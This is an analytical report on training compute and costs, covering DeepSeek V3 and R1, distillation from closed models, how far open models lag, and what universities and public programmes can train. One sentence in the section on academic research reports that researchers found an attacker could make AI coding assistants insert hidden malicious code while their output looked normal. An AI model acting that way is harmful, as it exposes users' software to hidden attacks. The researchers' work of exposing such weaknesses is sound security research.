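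Better training efficiency explains little of universities' success in reproducing AlphaFold 2. OpenFold kept DeepMind's design unchanged, and its chips' total peak computation was almost nine times that of a single DeepMind run, although it also trained a second branch of the model. Later engineering mainly saved time. NVIDIA cut the first training stage from seven days to 12.4 hours on 1,056 H100s, but those 13,000 chip-hours would cost about $36,000 at the same rental price, compared with about $21,500 for DeepMind's first stage at Google's list price. Boltz-1's fourfold saving is better evidence that efficiency helped, though nobody has separated the effect of better methods from that of a shorter run.

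OpenFold could match a leading model about two years after AlphaFold 2 partly because there was limited room left for improvement on single proteins. AlphaFold 2's predictions were already about as accurate as laboratory measurements for most of the contest proteins. Language models have not reached a comparable ceiling. If the best ones keep improving by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a group that takes two years to match today's best model will be about 28 points behind the frontier by then.

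## Companies with a tenth of the compute: DeepSeek and other open-model developers

Several Chinese AI companies have far more chips than any university group but far fewer than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to an April 2026 analysis by Anson Ho for Epoch AI. These two companies, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot, have released many of their models as open-weight models, or open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Closed models are available only through their developers' services. If better methods cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute at companies like these, they are unlikely to make up for a much larger one at a university.

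### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. On standard tests it did about as well as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of training V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between chips.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
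|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 hourly rent is an assumption. At the October 2026 transaction price for renting H100s, the same hours would cost $7.6 million. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, and buying that many H100s at $400,000 per eight-chip server would cost about $100 million.

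The total excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. If those added as much as Cottier and colleagues found for other large models, the full compute cost was between $7 million and $22 million. Post-training also looks cheap partly because DeepSeek trained V3 to reason using the outputs of one of its R1 models. The $10,000 apparently excludes the cost of building that model.

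V3 was still efficient for its time. Sanderson and colleagues compare it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times V3's GPU-hours, and performed no better. The difference comes almost entirely from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Meta's model uses all 405 billion, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Both developers trained on about 15 trillion tokens and ran their chips at about a third of the 16-bit peak.

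A university cluster with 500 H100s would need nearly eight months to supply V3's chip-hours. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule C = 6ND.

### R1 and a tenfold difference in training compute

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built it by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, the version before post-training. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics, coding or logic question, and a program checked them. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, then gave each answer a weight:

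A_i = (r_i − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers to that question. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

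Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so V3's pretraining made up about four-fifths of the total. Its estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little. If both figures are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 about four months later with a tenth of the training compute.

Two other pairs in Epoch AI's data look similar. The scores are from its capability index, and each has an uncertainty of several points.

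| Closed model | Score | FLOP | Later open model | Score | FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 11 |

Ordinary progress during the delay explains only part of these ratios. Even at Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year, three months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8, and just under six months by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about four unexplained in each case. The open developers may have used better methods than the closed ones, or learned from closed models' outputs. The compute estimates may also be wrong. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's compute.

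### Inventing better methods

Ho considers three ways a company with little compute could keep up with rivals that have more: it could invent better methods faster, copy its rivals' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Each one narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

DeepSeek's record supports the case for invention. The company developed GRPO, which uses fewer resources than the standard reinforcement-learning method it replaced, and multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information about earlier tokens that a model has to keep in memory while generating text. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for such savings. It also means smaller training runs, so a risky idea that ruins one wastes less money.

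Ho nevertheless thinks richer companies probably innovate faster. They can run more experiments and test at larger scale, and some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. They also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

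That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because rich companies may not have needed much compute to produce these ideas. Barnett estimates that about half of a sample of important innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, which supports this explanation. Ho concedes the point but replies that the richer companies still produced the ideas first. Either way, nothing suggests that poorer companies invent enough faster than rich ones to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

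### Copying the frontier's methods

Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it, and is often quick. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and the RoseTTAFold group had reproduced AlphaFold 2's approach, also within months. Knowing that a method works removes much of the risk of looking for it. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement.

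But a company that knows exactly what to do still has to train the model. If that takes three months, its rivals have three more months to improve theirs. In practice, it also has to work out details that the original developer kept secret. Ho points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They still need an expensive research programme despite having access to other companies' ideas, so the published price of a final run is a poor guide to the budget a competitor needs. Their spending on experiments doesn't measure the cost of copying, though, because some of the experiments presumably test their own ideas.

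Copying also works in both directions. Frontier companies read DeepSeek's papers and can inspect its models, while DeepSeek learns much less about theirs. Researchers move from rich companies to poorer ones, and from poorer companies and universities to rich ones. To gauge the size of such effects, Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2–3%. Market value is only loosely related to training efficiency, so the study is weak evidence about AI. The two-way flow is a better reason to doubt that copying favours poorer companies by anything like a factor of ten.

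### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the only one of Ho's three routes that clearly favours the poorer side. A "student" model usually learns from a stronger "teacher" in four steps:

1. The developer collects questions or tasks that cover the skills the student should learn.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer removes wrong or badly written answers.
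4. The student trains on the rest, learning to predict each token of the teacher's answer.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. For each position in the text, the loss is

−Σ p_teacher(v) × ln p_student(v)

where the sum covers every possible token v. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "but" 40%. The student then learns both numbers. A customer using an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a closed model, usually sees only the chosen word, so the loss becomes −ln p_student(chosen token). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data.

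DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models that other companies had already pretrained. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. By the rule C = 6ND, training a 32-billion-parameter student on this text once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, this would cost about $1,500 in rented H100 time, or take less than three days on one group's eight-chip machine. Building R1 took about 5,000 times as much compute.

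Epoch AI lists the results for the student models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MATH is a collection of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
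| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, its margin above chance is only about a fifth of R1's. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could retain the same broad range of abilities.

### Narrow tests and broad ability

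How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. For the R1 students, Ho found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A student improves most at the kinds of problem in its training examples, and a developer can choose examples that resemble a well-known test. A small model also has less room to store facts, so it may learn a method for solving equations without learning the chemistry a science question requires.

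The estimated savings from distillation are smaller when models are compared across many tests. Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat open models of similar size after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 mini scores 145.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gap equal to about four months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. Ho tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities. But savings in tokens or parameters don't translate directly into savings in training compute, so the size of the reduction is little more than a guess.

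Independent tests suggest that open models' published scores can overstate their ability, whether or not distillation is the cause. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own set, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, but it scored 44% against Opus's 60% on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, and 46% against Opus's 63% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

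### If frontier companies restrict access

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, though DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. At Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens, this much text would cost at most $4–10 million, about the same as the final training run of DeepSeek-V3.

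Frontier companies can make this harder by hiding their models' reasoning, as Google did with Gemini, or by offering their best models only to selected customers. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that hiding the reasoning will work, because a customer can ask a model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer. When an AI agent edits files and runs commands on a customer's computer, the customer can also record every step. A company that sells a coding tool built on a closed model can even train its own model to produce the final version of the code that users accepted.

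Withholding a model altogether would be more effective, because a rival cannot train on outputs it never sees. But it would also cost the developer revenue, and Interconnects expects that no leading company will risk giving up its API. If frontier companies did restrict access, open developers would have to train on the outputs of older or weaker models, and they would probably fall further behind.

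Distillation also can't replace a company's own reinforcement learning. In methods such as GRPO, a model learns from its own answers, and generating them uses most of the compute. A developer with few chips can use a teacher model's answers to give its model a good start, but it still needs enough compute for the reinforcement learning that follows.

### How far behind open models are in late 2026

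The best open model was three months behind closed models in the newest measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests and found when a public closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

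These figures change from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day while no better open model appeared. Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, with no clear trend.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. The lag is longer for some specific skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured that lag on cybersecurity tasks in October, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling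 IKEA furniture from photographs. Together with CAISI's eight months, these results suggest that a combined index understates the lag on at least some practical work. All these measures compare public models, so the lag behind frontier companies' private models is longer.

### Can efficiency close a tenfold gap?

Ho concludes that efficiency gains, mostly from distillation, shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably don't close it. Ho thinks the lag of Chinese and open developers has stayed fairly constant because the compute gap hasn't changed much either. If American companies' new data centres widen that gap, the lag should grow. Ho admits that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn the conclusion.

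The best evidence against Ho is how short the lag has been for companies with so much less compute. Patel explains this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) by arguing that most progress comes from more and better data, which rivals can copy through a public API. They can't copy a company's training settings or small changes to its network that way, so catching up would have been harder if those drove progress. On this view, a company that pays experts to write thousands of examples also helps its rivals train their next model. *What I learned this week* guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of what a frontier model can do, which would cost $25 million at Opus 4.6's price.

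Amazon is also evidence that compute is not the whole explanation. It is one of the world's largest operators of AI data centres, yet its best open model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. But a company's total supply of chips is a poor guide to how many it used for one model.

Patel's argument explains fast catching up better than it explains how a poorer company could match the leaders. Rivals copy secret training methods, as they did with o1, so a short lag doesn't prove that data matters most. DeepSeek made little use of Claude, by Anthropic's count, though it may have learned from other models. A company that relies on a rival's outputs also has to wait for the rival to build the model that produces them. A model can occasionally surpass the one it learned from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than Anthropic's larger Opus model for a time, and Interconnects suggests this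 was partly because it had learned from versions of Opus. But Anthropic had frontier-scale compute and unrestricted access to both models.

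## What universities and public institutes can train

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. In 2024, a typical academic researcher could use four chips for a few days at a time. Public supercomputers and national research programmes give some academics much more, but far less than a frontier company has.

### The compute divide

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses the term "compute divide" for the difference in access to computing power between large companies and non-elite universities. The study analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Both large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 had increased their presence at major AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012, so the divide is partly between universities.

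*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines who built, among 650 notable models, those in the top quarter by training compute for their period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these top-quarter models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

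These shares can fall even while universities train larger models than before. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Groups with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other groups, and about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. This difference is much smaller than the gap at the frontier, probably because most papers, even from companies, report fairly small experiments.

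Academics increasingly worked on models that companies had already trained. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied or experimented with BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. Academics also wrote a smaller share of the papers in subfields whose abstracts mentioned large-scale computing more often. That correlation does not prove that a lack of chips drove academics out, since companies may prefer subfields with commercial uses.

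The newest counts are even more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87, universities and companies together five, universities alone one, and other organisations two. These figures cover all notable models, not only the most compute-intensive, so they do not continue the earlier series. Epoch AI also chooses the models by hand, partly for their performance and citations, and may miss academic work that does not set records.

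Epoch AI's 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers found that the share of computing performance owned by companies also rose, from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest.

### What one group's hardware can do

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024 about their hardware. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks in better-equipped groups, and only 10% had access to H100s. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not represent academics in general.

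The team then tested how long such hardware would take to train well-known models. They kept each model's original training recipe and changed only how the computer carried it out. Some changes have no drawback, such as compiling the code for the chip or using a faster program for attention. Others save memory at some cost in speed:

- The chip discards intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them.
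- Several chips each store part of the model instead of a full copy.
- The computer moves some of the numbers to its ordinary memory.

These memory-saving methods often made training faster overall, because the freed memory let each chip process more text at once. On average, the best combination for each setup was 4.3 times as fast as the default settings. These combinations also made some runs possible that would otherwise have run out of memory. The table gives estimated training times in days for Pythia, a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card.

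| Parameters | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training it on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best settings. The 18-day run would use 72 GPU-days, almost two-thirds fewer than the original.

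The 18-day estimate looks too low. Pythia-1B trained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule C = 6ND. Four A100s at peak speed could perform only 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 18 days, so the estimate implies utilisation of more than 90%, far above the usual 30–50%. The 41-day estimate implies a more plausible 41%. Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from a few training steps on random data, so a full run would probably take longer than 18 days.

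The test kept the original recipes, so it also left out later advances in algorithms and data. The $998 model from September 2026 used slightly less compute than Pythia-1B and took 43 hours on eight newer chips. A group that wants a good small model can now train one in days, but a group that needs to reproduce an older model exactly, for instance to change one part of its training and compare the results, gains only from faster hardware and software.

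Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four H100s could train Pythia-1B in eight days, while two gaming cards would take 108 days. In 2024, the H100s would have cost $130,000 to buy and the gaming cards $4,000. Renting four H100s for eight days at the October 2026 transaction price would cost about $2,100. That is small compared with a researcher's salary, but it does not help a group with no rental budget.

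Some universities have also bought much better hardware. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a supercomputer with 264 H200s for researchers across Utah. It is part of a $50 million, five-year partnership between the state, the University of Utah, a family foundation and two technology companies. At 40% utilisation, the full machine could perform 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, enough to train Pythia-1B 150 times. But the university's computing centre already has more than 2,000 users and collaborators, and the new machine is also open to teachers and local businesses.

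### National programmes and the size of an award

Researchers in the United States can apply for more computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers time on public supercomputers as well as computing, software and model access donated by companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but according to Government Executive (2026) it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's AI infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. This money will pay for coordination, a shared website and user support, so it will add few chips.

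Applying to the NAIRR Pilot is fairly easy. Proposals are under three pages, and successful applicants hear within three months, according to Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, and a research group then has 12 months to use its allocation. Smaller start-up awards last up to three months, and NAIRR reviews those requests within two weeks.

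The awards vary too much for one figure to be typical. Nobel laureate David Baker's protein design group received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NVIDIA gave each project it supported at least four eight-GPU DGX machines for a month or more, a minimum of about 23,000 GPU-hours. At the upper end, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 A100-hours to train a set of language models for research on memorisation.

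At 40% utilisation, the Hubble award is worth

200,000 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.4 = 9.0 × 10²² FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1,100 such awards. If Baker's 5,000 hours were also on A100s, that award provided 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the same run would need about 45,000 awards of that size.

Even the whole programme could not supply enough compute for a run of that size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in August 2024 that the initial resources came to about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one machine in a supercomputer). It put the compute allocated to AI projects at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. At 40% utilisation, this would be about 1% of 10²⁶ FLOP, and many projects shared it. Most of the capacity came from Summit, an older supercomputer that was due to close two months later.

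NAIRR has since gained newer machines. The systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 include 1,360 H100s and closely related chips at five computing centres. A single project using all of these chips at 40% utilisation would need almost six years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice, projects share them.

Companies' donations are a less dependable source. NSF lists $24 million of cloud computing from NVIDIA and $20 million of credits from Microsoft among their contributions to the pilot. The two would pay for less than a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at the October rental price. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause", but Microsoft's was still available.

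NSF is also paying for a much larger supercomputing facility in Texas. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) put its total funding at about $457 million and expected it to start operating in the 2027 financial year. Antypas, who directed that office, also said after the pilot's first year that researchers might have to form consortia for the largest projects.

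### Apertus and Olmo 3

Swiss institutions formed such a consortium. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes open language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Seven other institutions took part, including a law firm that was involved because the consortium wanted its training data to comply with the law. Switzerland had unusually good hardware for this. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the country's universities were about to share 10,000 H100s, seven times as many as in NAIRR's five newer systems.

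The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 with an ordinary processor. It has the same size and amount of training text as the Meta model in the first worked example, so it also took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 4,096 chips would take 45 days to do this much computation.

Meta had released its model in April 2024, 17 months before Apertus. The consortium could therefore match a training run by one of the world's largest companies, but only after that delay. If algorithms and data had improved 2.8-fold a year in the meantime, Apertus should have performed like a Meta model trained with more than four times the compute, but it showed no such lead. This is likely in part because the consortium had different aims. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than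 English, and the consortium left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Both choices left less compute or data that could otherwise have raised scores on English tests.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, used less compute and got better results in mathematics and reasoning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $2.75 million, or $3.8 million at the October 2026 price. The total includes post-training and at least one day lost to instability during reinforcement learning, but excludes earlier experiments.

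Olmo 3 competes with Alibaba's Qwen3 models after learning from roughly 6 trillion tokens, against their 36 trillion. Because Olmo 3 and the Qwen3 model it is usually compared with both have about 32 billion parameters, pretraining also took about a sixth of the compute:

6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion = 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Olmo 3 is good evidence that a public institute can train efficiently, but not all of the savings came from Ai2's own methods. Ai2 also used distillation, so Olmo 3 benefited from the compute that companies had used to train stronger models.

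Ai2 then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. This last stage of training alone took 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $310,000 at the October price for H100s. Most research groups could not spend that much on one experiment.

Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits only the careful selection of training data. Olmo's long reinforcement-learning run and its use of other models' outputs are at least as likely to have helped. The two models may also still differ in capability despite matching on those benchmarks.

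Ai2 calls Olmo 3.1 Think the best fully open model of its size. Outsiders can download the training data and code of a fully open model, as well as its parameters. Ai2 compares Olmo with models including Apertus and K2-V2, another 70-billion-parameter model, from a project led by a university in Abu Dhabi.

The table compares these runs and allocations with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is an upper bound on the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The rental costs assume H100s at $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, so they differ from what the developers paid.

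| Training run or allocation | FLOP | Equivalent rent | Number needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | $3,500 | 56,000 |
| NAIRR award of 5,000 A100-hours | 2.2 × 10²¹ | $4,300 | 45,000 |
| NAIRR award of 200,000 A100-hours | 9.0 × 10²² | $173,000 | 1,100 |
| Utah's 264 H200s for 30 days | 2.7 × 10²³ | $520,000 | 370 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | $2.2 million | 87 |
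| Apertus 70B, pretraining | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $12 million | 16 |

A few public institutions can therefore train models within a factor of about 100 of that threshold, while an ordinary research group falls short of it by a factor of tens of thousands. In relative terms, Apertus is closer to the frontier than to what a single group can train.

### Research without frontier training

Most academics do not train large models from scratch. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, between 70% and 80% of researchers used their GPUs for work such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones, and 57% reported analysing how models behave. Only 17% pretrained models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

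Evaluation needs little compute compared with training, so researchers can expose weaknesses in models they could never have trained themselves. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a simulated environment in which researchers at Cornell University test whether AI systems can tie and untie knots. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal.

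Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network produces its answers, needs access to the numbers inside the model. Open-weight models provide this, but the largest are too big for most groups' machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, runs large open models on a shared supercomputer and lets researchers who lack the hardware examine and alter the models' internal calculations remotely. Antypas describes it as suitable for models with a trillion parameters.

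Some questions require training a model, because the researchers need to control what it learns from. In the Hubble project, for example, Wei and colleagues wanted to know when a language model memorises private or copyrighted text. Studying a finished company model rarely settles this, because a sentence the model can reproduce may have appeared many times in the training data or may just be easy to predict.

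The team trained models in pairs that differed only in text inserted into the training data, such as invented biographies, book passages and test questions. They chose at random how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times, so they could measure the effect of repetition directly. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, too little to harm the models' general abilities. The main set had eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. By the rule C = 6ND, training all eight took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which fits within the 200,000 A100-hours at about 29% utilisation.

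Models memorised an item less when the rest of the training set was larger. For instance, a password that appears once is easier to extract from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training. Developers could therefore reduce the risk of extraction by adding more ordinary text and placing sensitive material at the start of training.

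These results are useful to companies too, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the results hold at the frontier. Meta trained Llama 3 on 30 times as many tokens as the largest Hubble models, and larger models may memorise differently. Other academic experiments have the same limitation. A group with one eight-chip machine can find a better training method, as the NanoGPT speedrun showed, but it cannot test whether the method still helps at 10²⁶ FLOP. It also cannot repeat a reinforcement-learning run as large as a frontier company's.

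Secrecy also prevents academics from doing some research that they have the resources for. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's report, 80 came without training code, and 45 were available only through an API. Researchers can send prompts to an API model and score its answers, but they cannot inspect its parameters, remove part of its training data or see what it had learned halfway through training. More computing would not help unless companies also gave them access.

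When outsiders cannot afford to repeat an experiment, a mistaken explanation can last for years. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images to text. Researchers initially credited its success to its training objective, which was to match each image with its caption. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that it took about three years for more carefully controlled experiments to show that this objective deserved less credit. Researchers at Google ran those experiments.

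## How the trends add up: a calculation of the academic lag

How long a university must wait before it can train today's best model depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve and how fast its own budget grows. Whether the wait gets longer for each new model also depends on how fast frontier spending grows. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues described how these trends interact but did not include numerical rates in their model.

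### The access effect and the performance effect

Their model has two steps. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns an investment of i dollars into compute, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that compute into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so reaching a given performance takes a smaller investment (the access effect) and a given investment yields higher performance (the performance effect).

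Pilz and colleagues consider a leading company, a smaller company and a group with little compute, such as an academic laboratory. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the leading company reaches it first because it invests the most. The smaller company reaches it next, then the academics, but by then the leader has a better model. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability, and they expect it to be short.

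Equal efficiency gains leave the compute gap unchanged. A company that rents enough H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP pays about $190 million, roughly 12,000 times the $16,000 that an academic group pays to rent eight for a month. If better algorithms cut the FLOP needed threefold in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, the company and the group can each do 4.2 times as much with the same money, and the ratio between them is still 12,000.

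### When a lead can shrink

A lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling, which may be the point where further improvement has no practical benefit. For example, if a voice-controlled device recognises only a fixed set of commands, better accuracy on rare words doesn't make it more useful.

A company can keep its commercial advantage after losing its technical one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to switch. In trading or litigation, where one side wins at the other's expense, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot. These effects matter less to universities, which mostly want to do research rather than win customers.

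Diminishing returns could have a similar effect to a ceiling. In a brief, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) argues that each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the last, so "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones over time.

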